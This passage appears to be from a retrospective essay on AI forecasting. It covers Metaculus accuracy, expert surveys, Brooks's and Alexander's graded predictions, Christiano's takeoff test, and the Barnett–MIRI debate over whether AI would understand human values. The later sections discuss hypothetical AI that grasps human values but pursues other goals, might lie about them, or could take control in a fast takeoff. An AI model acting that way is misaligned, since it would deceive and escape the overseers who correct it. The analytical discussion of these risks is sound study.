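An early "yes" would cut the reward further. If the machine had passed the exam on 1 December 2026, the remaining years up to 2035 would have counted as zeros, and a user who had been certain from the first day would have earned about 55 points. The rule makes sense because the question can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. Without it, people could gain by forecasting close to 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later.

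The score is still proper, so users gain nothing by lying, but they have little incentive to think carefully about a forecast or to update it when it goes out of date. A 2017 forecast on a question like this is probably sincere, but the user may have spent only ten seconds on it.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Researchers have scored Metaculus's AI forecasts several times, mostly on much shorter-term questions. A July 2021 review covered 64 resolved questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes the review's result as weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected faster progress than occurred.

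The reviewer took the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the outcome became obvious. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen, the forecasts implied about 17 would resolve "yes", and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the probability of so few would be only about 2.5%, but they weren't, since a general slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once.

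Another 16 questions asked for a number. Eight of the answers indicated faster or more dangerous AI than users expected, and eight indicated slower or less dangerous AI. Only two answers fell inside the range to which users had given a 50% chance, compared with about eight if users had been well calibrated. On these questions, users seem to have been overconfident rather than too hopeful or too fearful. The other seven questions asked for dates. Six of the events came earlier than users expected, but that was likely from the start, because a question about a distant event could have resolved by 2021 only if the event came soon.

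The crowd's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.203. Giving every question a 27% chance would have scored 0.196, which is slightly better, though nobody could have known in advance to choose 27%. All these questions lasted less than a year, and half lasted 77 days or less.

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo reported that the Metaculus community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions and 0.126 on all questions. Since always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25, he described its performance on AI as close to random.

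Metaculus replied that he had used only a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI (not the same 64 as in 2021), the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Metaculus also argued that 0.207 can be respectable on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will, on average, score worse than that on any question whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. In simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 on this set nearly a quarter of the time.

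The community's success was much clearer on 88 numerical questions. Metaculus scored these with a measure that works like a Brier score averaged over every possible threshold. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range.

The reply makes a persuasive case that users did better than chance, but always forecasting 50% is an easy standard to beat. In Grilo's data, about 37% of AI questions resolved "yes", and always forecasting 37% would score roughly 0.23. If the proportion was similar in Metaculus's larger set, the crowd's score of 0.207 was about a tenth better than that. A reader also pointed out that Metaculus was evaluating its own performance, and asked for the data and code.

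Grilo also broke the Brier scores down by how long before resolution people made the forecasts.

| Time before resolution | Number of AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
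| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

A year ahead, the community did slightly worse on AI than someone who always said 50%, while the Metaculus Prediction did very well. With only 13 questions, neither result is strong evidence, and the three-year row covers a single question. Grilo found only eight questions on any topic that he could score five years ahead, and the community did badly on them, scoring 0.278. So we can't tell from these scores whether Metaculus users in 2016 were any good at forecasting 2040.

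Prieto studied a tournament with prize money that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The average log score of the Metaculus Prediction was 0.701, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the range. The average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts were better than an even spread.

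Prieto found no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. A critic could use the first error to argue that forecasters were too slow to see AI coming, or the second to argue that they were caught up in hype. Prieto doubted that some of these questions, such as those about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, had much to do with AI progress.

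Neither Prieto nor the earlier studies counted how many of their questions were written before 2020. The closest to a pre-2020 set is a series that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020, which Prieto describes in an appendix. Leading forecasters and AI safety experts answered it, and 34 questions had resolved. On the 11 numerical ones, the average log score was 1.766, far better than in the tournament. The forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. This is slight evidence against the idea that people who worry about AI exaggerate its pace, because the sample is small and safety experts were only part of the group.

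### What AI researchers said in 2016

The same year Anthony posted the parity question, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth replied, or 352 people. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the detailed results. The respondents knew far more about AI than the average Metaculus user, but each answered only once and nobody scored their answers for accuracy.

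The researchers asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines "full automation of labor" as the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers asked some people for the year by which an outcome would have a given chance of happening, and others how likely it was to happen by a given year. The table shows the median answers.

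| Outcome | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driving | 10 | 75% |
| Surgery | 30 | 20% |
| High-level machine intelligence | 40 | 10% |
| AI research | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 0.01% |

These answers can't all be right. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation must come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents expected it 50 years later. They also expected AI to be able to do every task ten years before it could do their own jobs.

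The question format also affected the answers. People who named a year gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, but those who had to give its probability in 40 years said 30%. Combining the two formats gave a 50% date of 2061 for high-level machine intelligence and 2138 for full automation. A writer can therefore quote different figures from the same survey to show either that experts in 2016 expected human-level AI within a career or that they thought it was a lifetime away.

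In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the researchers' forecasts for 32 narrower milestones with what had happened by 2023. Six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast, and about as many had come later or were overdue. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander's judges thought it did so that year. He concluded that their forecasts of the overall pace had been "just right".

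He trusted them less after Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. Nine of the milestones arrived sooner than this group expected and none later. Some had arrived before the survey, such as beating top poker players, which an AI did in 2019 but the median answer in 2022 put in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

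Alexander thought people judge how hard a task sounds and then give a conventional number of years, whatever the date. If a hard but possible task always sounds six years away, and somebody solves it in 2023, the people who answered in 2016 will look brilliant and those who answered in 2022 will look foolish, though both used the same method. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and giving the same number of years again.

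Alexander also could not have seen some of the 2016 survey's errors when he scored it in 2023. The median respondent expected AI to routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected this in 2037. By 2026 AI had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 clearly expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, even though they had been about right on school essays.

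In late 2019, another group of researchers recontacted some respondents from the 2016 survey for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), so they could compare old and new answers without relying on anyone's memory. They defined human-level AI as machines that can do "every or almost every" task people can do now. That is a slightly lower bar than the one in 2016, so someone could give a different date without having changed their mind.

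### Dates without dangers

The median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, if it ever existed, would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most of the experts Kruel had interviewed five years earlier thought extinction implausible. The 2016 category includes disasters short of extinction, and far more people answered that survey, so the difference doesn't show that the field had become more worried.

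Respondents also gave a median 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Yudkowsky's foom would take even less time, weeks or hours, so the typical researcher evidently thought it unlikely.

Metaculus had few comparable questions. In the July 2021 review, nearly all the resolved yes-or-no questions were about whether AI would achieve something by a certain date. The four exceptions were about things like whether a particular bot would win a tournament. Because the review covered resolved questions, it was bound to miss most questions about catastrophe, which take much longer to settle. But even the open questions about catastrophe mostly date from late 2018 onwards.

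Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (October 2018) asked whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred by 2100. The series defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The page later showed a forecast of 27%, from 410 people. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (January 2019) asked whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. That page later showed 30%, from 309 people.

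Both figures are conditional, so neither is the chance of an AI catastrophe. Calculated from the Metaculus Predictions for the series, that chance was about 3% in June 2022 and 6% in September 2023. These later figures can't show what users thought in 2018 either, and anyone who wants to know that would need to look up the stored history.

Forecasts of extinction, like bets on it, can't be rewarded if they turn out to be right. AI Impacts (2015) observes that this problem affects timelines too, because many people think human-level AI might cause extinction. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy on the extinction question was to give the lowest possible probability, since nobody would check the scores if it happened. Another replied that anyone forecasting for 2100 would almost certainly be dead by then or have stopped caring about points. That seems right, and it means that points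 give forecasters no reason either to cheat or to be accurate.

The archive also doesn't record whether forecasters welcomed or feared advances in AI, because Metaculus asks users for a probability, not for their reasons or their view of the danger. A user who gives parity before 2040 a 96% chance may be looking forward to it or dreading it. We know more about the founder, Aguirre, than about the forecasters. He had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (2017), which works on AI safety and interviewed him about predicting AI in July 2017. His interest in the subject explains why the site had such questions so early, but it isn't evidence of what the people who answered them feared.

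More recent surveys have collected this information. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Readers can therefore compare how accurately the group predicted 2025 benchmark results with how worried it was about AI. With the same details for the Metaculus users of 2016, we could check whether the people who most feared AI also expected it soonest.

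## Blog predictions and comment threads as language models appeared, 2018 and 2019

Metaculus asked its users only for numbers, but in early 2018 two bloggers, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, published predictions about AI with dates and reasons. Both later graded their own predictions. Researchers had described the transformer only the previous summer, and no language model built with it had yet attracted public attention.

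### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks had worked on AI since 1976 and had founded a company that makes cleaning robots. On 1 January 2018 he listed predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He complained that pundits could make wild claims about AI without taking responsibility for being wrong.

He gave dates instead of probabilities. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by then, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he took to end in 2050. He thought AI was "less than 1% of the way" to human-level intelligence and physical ability, though he admitted he had made up the figure and said it might be ten times too high.

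In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settled a few more ahead of their dates. The table gives the main AI predictions.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
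| A "next big thing" after deep learning that people generally accept as such | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| Press and researchers mature beyond the Turing test as a measure of progress | NET 2022 | Right |
| Conversational agent with long-term context that avoids "recognizable and repeated patterns" | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Right, and no plausible demo yet |
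| Robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Right, and much further off |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, affordable product NET 2035 | No demo yet |
| "Dexterous robot hands generally available" | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
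| Robot that understands its own existence, or ours, as a six-year-old understands people | NIML | Open |

If Brooks writes that something will come no earlier than 2028, he is right whether it comes in 2029 or 2129. Only five of the 14 rows in his AI table have a "by" date, which slow progress could prove wrong. So the scorecards fairly test whether he underestimated AI, but hardly test whether he overestimated it. Brooks seems to know this, since he expects to one day mark two of his Mars predictions as "not wrong".

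Rodney Brooks deserves less credit than he claims for predicting the "next big thing". Asked whether he saw language models coming, he answers "No and yes". He had written that the breakthrough would grow out of work already in print, and the transformer paper dates from June 2017. But he had no idea that the breakthrough would be language models, and he says he was lucky with the date. In January 2022 he was still writing that AI was "back in phlogiston land", a reference to a discarded theory of fire, according to the blog post *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022). In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic.

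Language models are also a form of deep learning, so it is odd to count them as something beyond it. A commenter called Yann, presumably the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, raised this problem under the original post. He agreed with almost all of it but wanted to replace "deep learning" with "supervised learning", which means training on examples labelled by people. Brooks replied that the techniques were here to stay but that the hype would move to "a new poster child". Yann's amendment would have made the prediction plainly right, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. To defend his original wording, Brooks has to rely on his reply, which still predicted that the next bubble would form around "something different".

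He may have been too hard on himself about conversational agents. By January 2024 he accepted that ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation without falling into repeated patterns. In 2026 he marked the prediction as a miss because language models had no proper memory of earlier events beyond the text they were processing. Companies had by then added stored notes from past chats, which many users would have considered close enough.

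Brooks made the opposite choice with driverless taxis. He had predicted that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major US city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he refused to count it because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. In summer 2026 he allowed remote help when judging a different prediction, that such services would not reach 50 big cities before 2028, and was still right. If he had also allowed it for the 2032 prediction, he would have been wrong by about eight years.

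Brooks says he has never altered the text of his predictions, but one date has changed. The original post predicts the first restricted driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, while the 2026 tables say no earlier than 2021. This is probably a copying error, and it makes little difference to his score.

Brooks made his biggest mistake about AI in a paragraph under the table, where he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things and that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". That still describes robots but not language models, since one model can translate, write software and answer questions about medicine. In January 2026 he was still describing coding assistants as specialised models in a "narrow use field". He never gave the claim a row in the table or a date, so his scorecards don't cover it.

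### Alexander's predictions for 2023

Scott Alexander posted his predictions in *Five More Years* (2018) on 15 February 2018 and graded them in *grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023). Unlike Brooks, he gave probabilities. He asked readers who disagreed to publish their own predictions, and said he was tired of people offering to bet and would only consider "overwhelmingly good odds".

| Alexander's prediction | Probability | His grading | Brier score |
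|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person can hail a self-driving car "in at least one US city" | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| "…in at least five of ten largest US cities" | 30% | False | 0.09 |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced "at least 5% of US truck drivers" | 10% | False | 0.01 |
| "Average person can buy a self-driving car for less than $100,000" | 30% | False | 0.09 |
| "AI beats a top human player at Starcraft" | 70% | True | 0.09 |
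| "MIRI still exists in 2023" | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| AI risk as a field feels "more/same/less widely accepted than today" | 50%/40%/10% | More | Not a yes-or-no item |

His average score on the six yes-or-no items is 0.06, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. All six turned out the way he thought more likely. If his probabilities were right and the items independent, that would happen only about 20% of the time, so he was either a bit lucky or underconfident.

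He did worse in his other sections. He gave himself an F for American politics, where he had put a 1% chance on the Supreme Court substantially overturning *Roe v. Wade* by 2023. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.98, more than twice the total for the six AI items. Quoting only the AI section would make him look like a much better forecaster than he was.

Alexander also wrote that he expected spectacular achievements in AI, with "nobody being willing to say the spectacular achievements signify anything broader". People would dismiss victories at harder games as a parlour trick and outstanding translation as brute force. He thought that "if AI can generate images and even stories to a prompt", everyone would agree this was totally different from real art. He expected no obvious mass unemployment from automation, and thought AI safety would get about the same share of public attention as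 in 2018.

He gave this an A, writing "I think I nailed this". The part about unemployment deserves it. But *grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* also includes new predictions, where he wrote, "We seem to be in the beginning of a slow takeoff." So by then he, at least, was willing to say that the achievements signified something broader. He presumably meant that respectable people would refuse to say so, which is easier to defend but much harder to check. The timing also helped him, because public concern about AI grew a lot in the spring of 2023, just after he had graded himself.

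The remark about images and stories later surprised Alexander, who couldn't work out how he had come up with it and hadn't thought it was "even on the radar back then". Hindsight bias usually makes people remember having expected more than they did, but Alexander remembered expecting less. Without the old post, he would probably have told people in good faith that nobody in 2018 was thinking about such things. He never assigned the prediction a probability. He later called it the one he was proudest of, while conceding that it was conditional and that he hadn't asserted it strongly.

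### A StarCraft bet that nobody could settle

Alexander counted his StarCraft prediction as true, but two people who had bet on a similar question could not agree on whether it had happened. StarCraft is a strategy game in which players command armies in real time, so giving orders faster is an advantage. In January 2017 the blogger José Luis Ricón bet $100 that no program would beat StarCraft professionals in 2018. He made the bet with Miles Brundage, the AI policy researcher who had forecast AlphaGo's results. *A list of all my bets*, on Ricón's blog, still gives the result as "Unclear".

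The two men set the resolution date in May 2019 in case a match took place in 2018 but became public later. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa in December 2018, and DeepMind announced the results the next month. Metaculus users had failed to anticipate a similar delay when they were asked about Go three years earlier.

The terms of the bet didn't mention speed. DeepMind limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, but Ricón thought the limit may have been too loose, so the program could have won by giving orders faster than a person can. He thought the bet had "implicitly assumed" a fair match. Brundage seems to have won on the literal wording, because a bot beat professionals in 2018, but Ricón read the bet as being about strategy, which the matches didn't test cleanly.

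The bet had clear stakes and even odds, so it shows that Ricón thought a bot had at most a 50% chance of winning and Brundage thought it had at least a 50% chance. It is weaker evidence of how they would have judged AI's strategic ability, which was presumably what they cared about.

Alexander and Brooks disagree in a similar way about self-driving taxis, and each counts himself right about much the same cars. Alexander marked as true his prediction that an average person would be able to hail one in at least one American city by February 2023. Brooks insists that the services running in San Francisco that year were not driverless.

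### Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff

Nine days after Alexander's predictions, Paul Christiano published the essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the best record from before 2020 of what a believer in gradual change expected. Christiano still thought powerful AI would change the world enormously, and he argued about what would happen just before it did.

His central claim was that "merely very powerful" AI, which might produce economic growth of 50%, would come before incredibly powerful AI, which might make the economy double in a year. He thought the gap between the two would last years, as opposed to months or decades. Astral Codex Ten later quoted his testable version of this claim, which was that there would be "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling for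 the same reason.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. World output had been doubling about every 25 years, which is less than 3% a year. The word "complete" matters because if output doubled in one year after a long period of slow growth, it would also have doubled over the four years ending with that year, making the test true by definition. A reader noticed this and worked out that the four years have to end before the one year begins.

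Christiano supported the claim with an argument about incentives. If somebody can build a useful machine, they could probably have built a slightly worse one earlier, and companies would have wanted to. The obvious counterexample was human evolution, since only people build nuclear reactors even though chimpanzees are close relatives. He replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, in contrast, would look for every improvement that made their products more useful.

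### How readers answered him

A LessWrong thread on the essay opened on 25 February and had 66 comments when a list called *AI Takeoff* recorded it. One reader asked about the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as everyone else's but who was vastly better at inventing technology. The reader suggested that if such a small change in people could matter so much, a small change in a program might too. Christiano thought this was a weaker version of the chimpanzee argument. He then compared differences in human running speed with improvements in the land speed record, and reported that the comparison seemed to undermine his own point.

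Another reader suggested that researchers might be using the wrong kind of algorithm for some crucial problem, and that a better one could suddenly make a program a hundred times faster. Christiano asked for an example that had mattered economically, and said that even one would make him more sympathetic to the idea of a fast takeoff. The reader could offer only an unpublished result from their own research, which they admitted was niche.

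Yudkowsky's first quick comments were about Katja Grace's piece on the same subject, not Christiano's essay. He said Grace's piece had raised the level of debate, but he didn't see how the fact that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability accounted for our ancestors becoming good at science so quickly. In a separate conversation at about that time, his colleague Nate Soares said the main dispute was about where early improvements would come from. Soares expected new systems with much steeper learning curves than their predecessors, and thought one of them might pass all of human knowledge "in an afternoon" shortly after its developers switched it on.

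They didn't publish a full reply to Christiano at the time. In the LessWrong thread *any rebuttals of christiano and ai impacts on takeoff speeds*, someone on their side explained that they were busy and that their views had many parts to set out, so that people wouldn't infer that they now agreed with Christiano. Silence in old threads can be misleading. In 2008, the commenter called Unknown took Yudkowsky's silence to mean that he accepted the terms of their bet.

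Some readers recorded how the essay had changed their minds, which is unusually direct evidence of an argument's effect. One moved towards expecting gradual change because of the chimpanzee argument. Another, who already knew Christiano's view and had expected him to argue for it better, moved away from it. Christiano replied that people who knew his views should move away half the time on hearing his arguments, so he supposed he shouldn't be disappointed.

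The phrase "slow takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion. To one reader it suggested robots that had been walking around for decades, while Christiano was describing a few years of upheaval. Bostrom had used "slow" for a transition lasting decades or centuries, and would have called Christiano's version moderate. Christiano's view also implied that AI would affect the world sooner than a believer in a sudden jump would expect. A slow takeoff is not necessarily safer. One reader thought it might be worse in some respects, because well-behaved AIs would have to compete with badly behaved ones already in use.

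Christiano was less certain of a slow takeoff than his reputation suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance in early 2022, so a fast takeoff would count only mildly against his view.

By December 2026 world output had not doubled within four years, let alone within one, so his prediction is unresolved. Language models became useful and widely used long before any AI could do everything a person can, which is roughly what he described. But they have hardly affected economic growth so far, and a four-year doubling may not come before a one-year doubling. If the world economy grew by about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would need to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. Anyone who expects AI to double the economy within a single year before the end of the decade probably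 has good reason to bet against him.

### GPT-2 and the quarrel over timelines

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from millions of web pages. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. GPT-2 could continue a passage for several paragraphs in a matching style, though the text often lost coherence.

Alexander replied within days in an essay called *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*. He was impressed that the model had picked up some ability to translate and summarise without being specifically trained to. A machine learning researcher had told him that it was only a pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander thought the same might be true of people. A year earlier he had predicted that nobody would draw wider conclusions from AI's achievements, but he drew some himself in this essay.

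Sarah Constantin, another blogger, found that GPT-2's text seemed fine when she skimmed it but not when she read it closely. She concluded that the model could pass a Turing test if the people judging it weren't concentrating.

Alexander worried about catastrophe from AI and took GPT-2 seriously, but the two views did not always go together. Jessica Taylor had been a researcher at MIRI, which existed to prevent such a catastrophe, but in July 2019 she published *The AI Timelines Scam* on LessWrong, arguing that people had strong incentives to say human-level AI was coming soon because such claims attract money and attention. She was especially suspicious of organisations that said their evidence had to stay secret for safety reasons, since nobody outside could check it.

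Sutskever's 2017 email gives her argument some support, because it combined bold forecasts with a request for more chips. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a forecast is wrong, and the sceptics had reputations to protect too. After seven more years of progress, the people who had said "soon" look much closer to the truth about timing, even if some of them said it for the reasons she suspected.

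Gwern was among those who expected bigger networks to keep getting better. After OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern wrote that deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted a particular theory of scaling, and cited a late-2019 newsletter that had made the same claim. The theory's early supporters included Sutskever and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In about 1998, Moravec extrapolated from computer prices to estimate that machines powerful enough for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

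Moravec made a real forecast, and its date has held up well for computing power. But Gwern's comment suggests that few people shared his expectation, because it describes the theory as an "extreme fringe" one that surprisingly turned out to be correct. A reader who replied first wrote "AI anxiety" in their diary on 3 June 2020, with a link to Gwern's newsletter about GPT-3. The reader thought a lot of AI safety researchers had also been wrong, because they had prepared for a hypothetical kind of AI instead of the kind that companies were building.

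### Who had language models in mind

Of these predictions, only Brooks's and Alexander's included anything resembling the chatbots of 2022 to 2026 before GPT-2 appeared. Alexander mentioned stories and images made to order as a possibility, but gave no probability. Brooks described a fluent conversational agent and dated its deployment to 2025. His was the closest dated forecast, although he thought AI was less than 1% of the way to human level. Christiano's test applies to any technology that speeds up growth, so it doesn't show whether he expected language to come first.

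Neither Brooks nor Alexander wrote that the program producing the stories or the conversation would also write software and do mathematics. Gwern and Alexander came closer to expecting that only after GPT-2 appeared. In a 2019 essay, Alexander treated the skills GPT-2 had not been taught as a sign of what larger models might do. After 2020, people disputed whether anyone should have expected machines to understand language sooner.

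## Disputes since 2020 over what each side had predicted

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people soon noticed that it followed ordinary instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Some concluded that the pessimists had been wrong. These critics said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand what people wanted, like a genie that takes every wish literally.

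### Whether AI would understand our wishes

The story behind this comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is inside a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome you specify happens. It doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to move her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

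The story is about how much a wish has to contain before it is safe. It could be misread as a story about a machine failing to understand that people want their mothers alive, but the Pump has no intelligence at all. Yudkowsky also wrote that the only safe genie is one that "shares all your judgment criteria", which is about what the genie wants as well as what it knows.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the essay, denying that he had ever thought superintelligent machines would find human values hard to predict. The note is a later reconstruction, and visitors now read it before the essay, but it seems to describe the essay accurately.

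In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguished his argument from the usual one by accepting that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. He argued that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to specify human values, meaning to produce an explicit function that says how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. An AI that understands our values might still lie about them or stay silent, so its programmers couldn't use what it knows, whereas GPT-4 answers when asked. Barnett concluded that MIRI had described two hard problems, writing down the goal and making an AI pursue it, and that the first had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected.

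The table sets out what Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares, all of MIRI, had written about each problem.

| Text | On writing down what we want | On making an AI pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay, 2007 | A safe wish has to contain a whole morality | A safe genie must share our values |
| Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, 2013 | Programmers must write the goal before they fully understand human values | The finished AI understands our values but still follows the goal they wrote |
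| Soares's paper on value learning, 2016 | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is "no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended" |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | An enchanted broom floods a room because its goal leaves out most of what its owner cares about | Developers must connect the AI's choice of actions to the right goal |
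| MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's full intentions is "implausible if not impossible" | Working out the intended goal is "not sufficient"; developers must also build the AI to pursue it |

Every row has an entry in both columns, so Barnett and his critics can both quote MIRI accurately. Barnett can use the left-hand column to show that MIRI worried about specification, and his critics can use the right-hand column to show that it worried about motivation. The 2017 agenda also proposed that AI might learn people's values from examples, just as a program can learn to recognise cats even though nobody can write a rule for doing so. This is roughly what Barnett thought had happened.

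Barnett's best evidence came from Arbital, a reference site with pages on AI alignment. According to one page, apparently from 2017, we would ideally want a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true values, and having one "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett, who assumed that Yudkowsky wrote the page, quoted it after Bensinger said that MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the problem. Bensinger's claim is hard to reconcile with the passage. The page may have been describing something far better than ordinary human judgment, since it refers to value "in all its glory". But Yudkowsky has also said that he would settle for an AI that reliably doesn't kill everyone.

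### What MIRI's staff replied

Yudkowsky responded that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful but don't address the main difficulty. Barnett answered, with some justification, that he had never claimed otherwise. Another reader pointed out that GPT-4 is not a superintelligence, so old quotations about what a superintelligence would understand don't address Barnett's argument.

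Bensinger wrote that MIRI's argument had never depended on AI being bad at language, and cited its 2014 research agenda, in which MIRI had taken care to make this clear. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language skills of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at general science, and that this had changed some of their expectations. He also thought MIRI should have been more explicit about "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its trainers intended.

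Soares went back to his own paper, found the line in its abstract about acting as intended, and took it as a sign that he didn't have hindsight bias. That line does support his memory, but the paper also contains the line about extracting preferences, so checking one sentence wasn't enough to answer Barnett.

A commenter called Gallabytes wrote that Yudkowsky had "very clearly" thought that AI would not understand human concepts until it was superintelligent, or very nearly so. When someone asked for a source, a participant found an old exchange. In it, a commenter had written that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky had replied, "Well said."

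The commenter went on to compare AI with computer chess, where programs needed a few decades to get from legal moves to beating grandmasters, and doubted that getting from English to control of the Earth would take that long. AI has understood English well for only a few years, so on that reading the prediction could still come true, although it looks like a failed one when taken alone. Gallabytes had also said that Yudkowsky thought language was a large part of the alignment problem, and the exchange is no evidence of that.

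The timing still matters, because if an AI learned English only just before superintelligence, people would have no time to use that skill to prepare. Barnett guessed that this was partly why MIRI had thought goals were so hard to specify. His guess fits Bensinger's concession and is probably the best explanation of the whole dispute.

Both the popular accusation and the claim that MIRI only ever worried about motivation are therefore wrong. The old texts can't show whether GPT-4 should have made MIRI more hopeful. That depends on whether an AI that can describe our values helps anyone control what a more powerful AI wants. One critic of Barnett observed that a programmer could always have written "phone a random person and ask what's good", but that this wouldn't have solved alignment. Others answered that a person on the phone is too slow and knows too little about the situation, whereas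 developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decision.

They also disagreed about why it should be harder to give an AI good goals than to give it understanding. MIRI's side argued that an AI with false beliefs about people will probably reason badly about other things too, so training tends to correct those beliefs, while an AI with bad goals can be just as good at physics as one with good goals. 1a3orn, who had graded the 2008 debate, replied that training punishes whatever the trainers choose to punish, including bad behaviour.

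Soares had called the flooding broom "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Barnett didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail that badly at such a simple task. MIRI's side said the example showed how hard it is to define a goal that a powerful optimiser could pursue to the limit and still do only a small, harmless job, and was never about a machine that misunderstands "fill". A reader objected that engineers were already training AI to do small jobs, and guessed that MIRI would say this training must stop working once AI makes plans too complex for people to supervise. If that is the theory, it implies very little about the systems of 2023, so their good behaviour hardly tests it.

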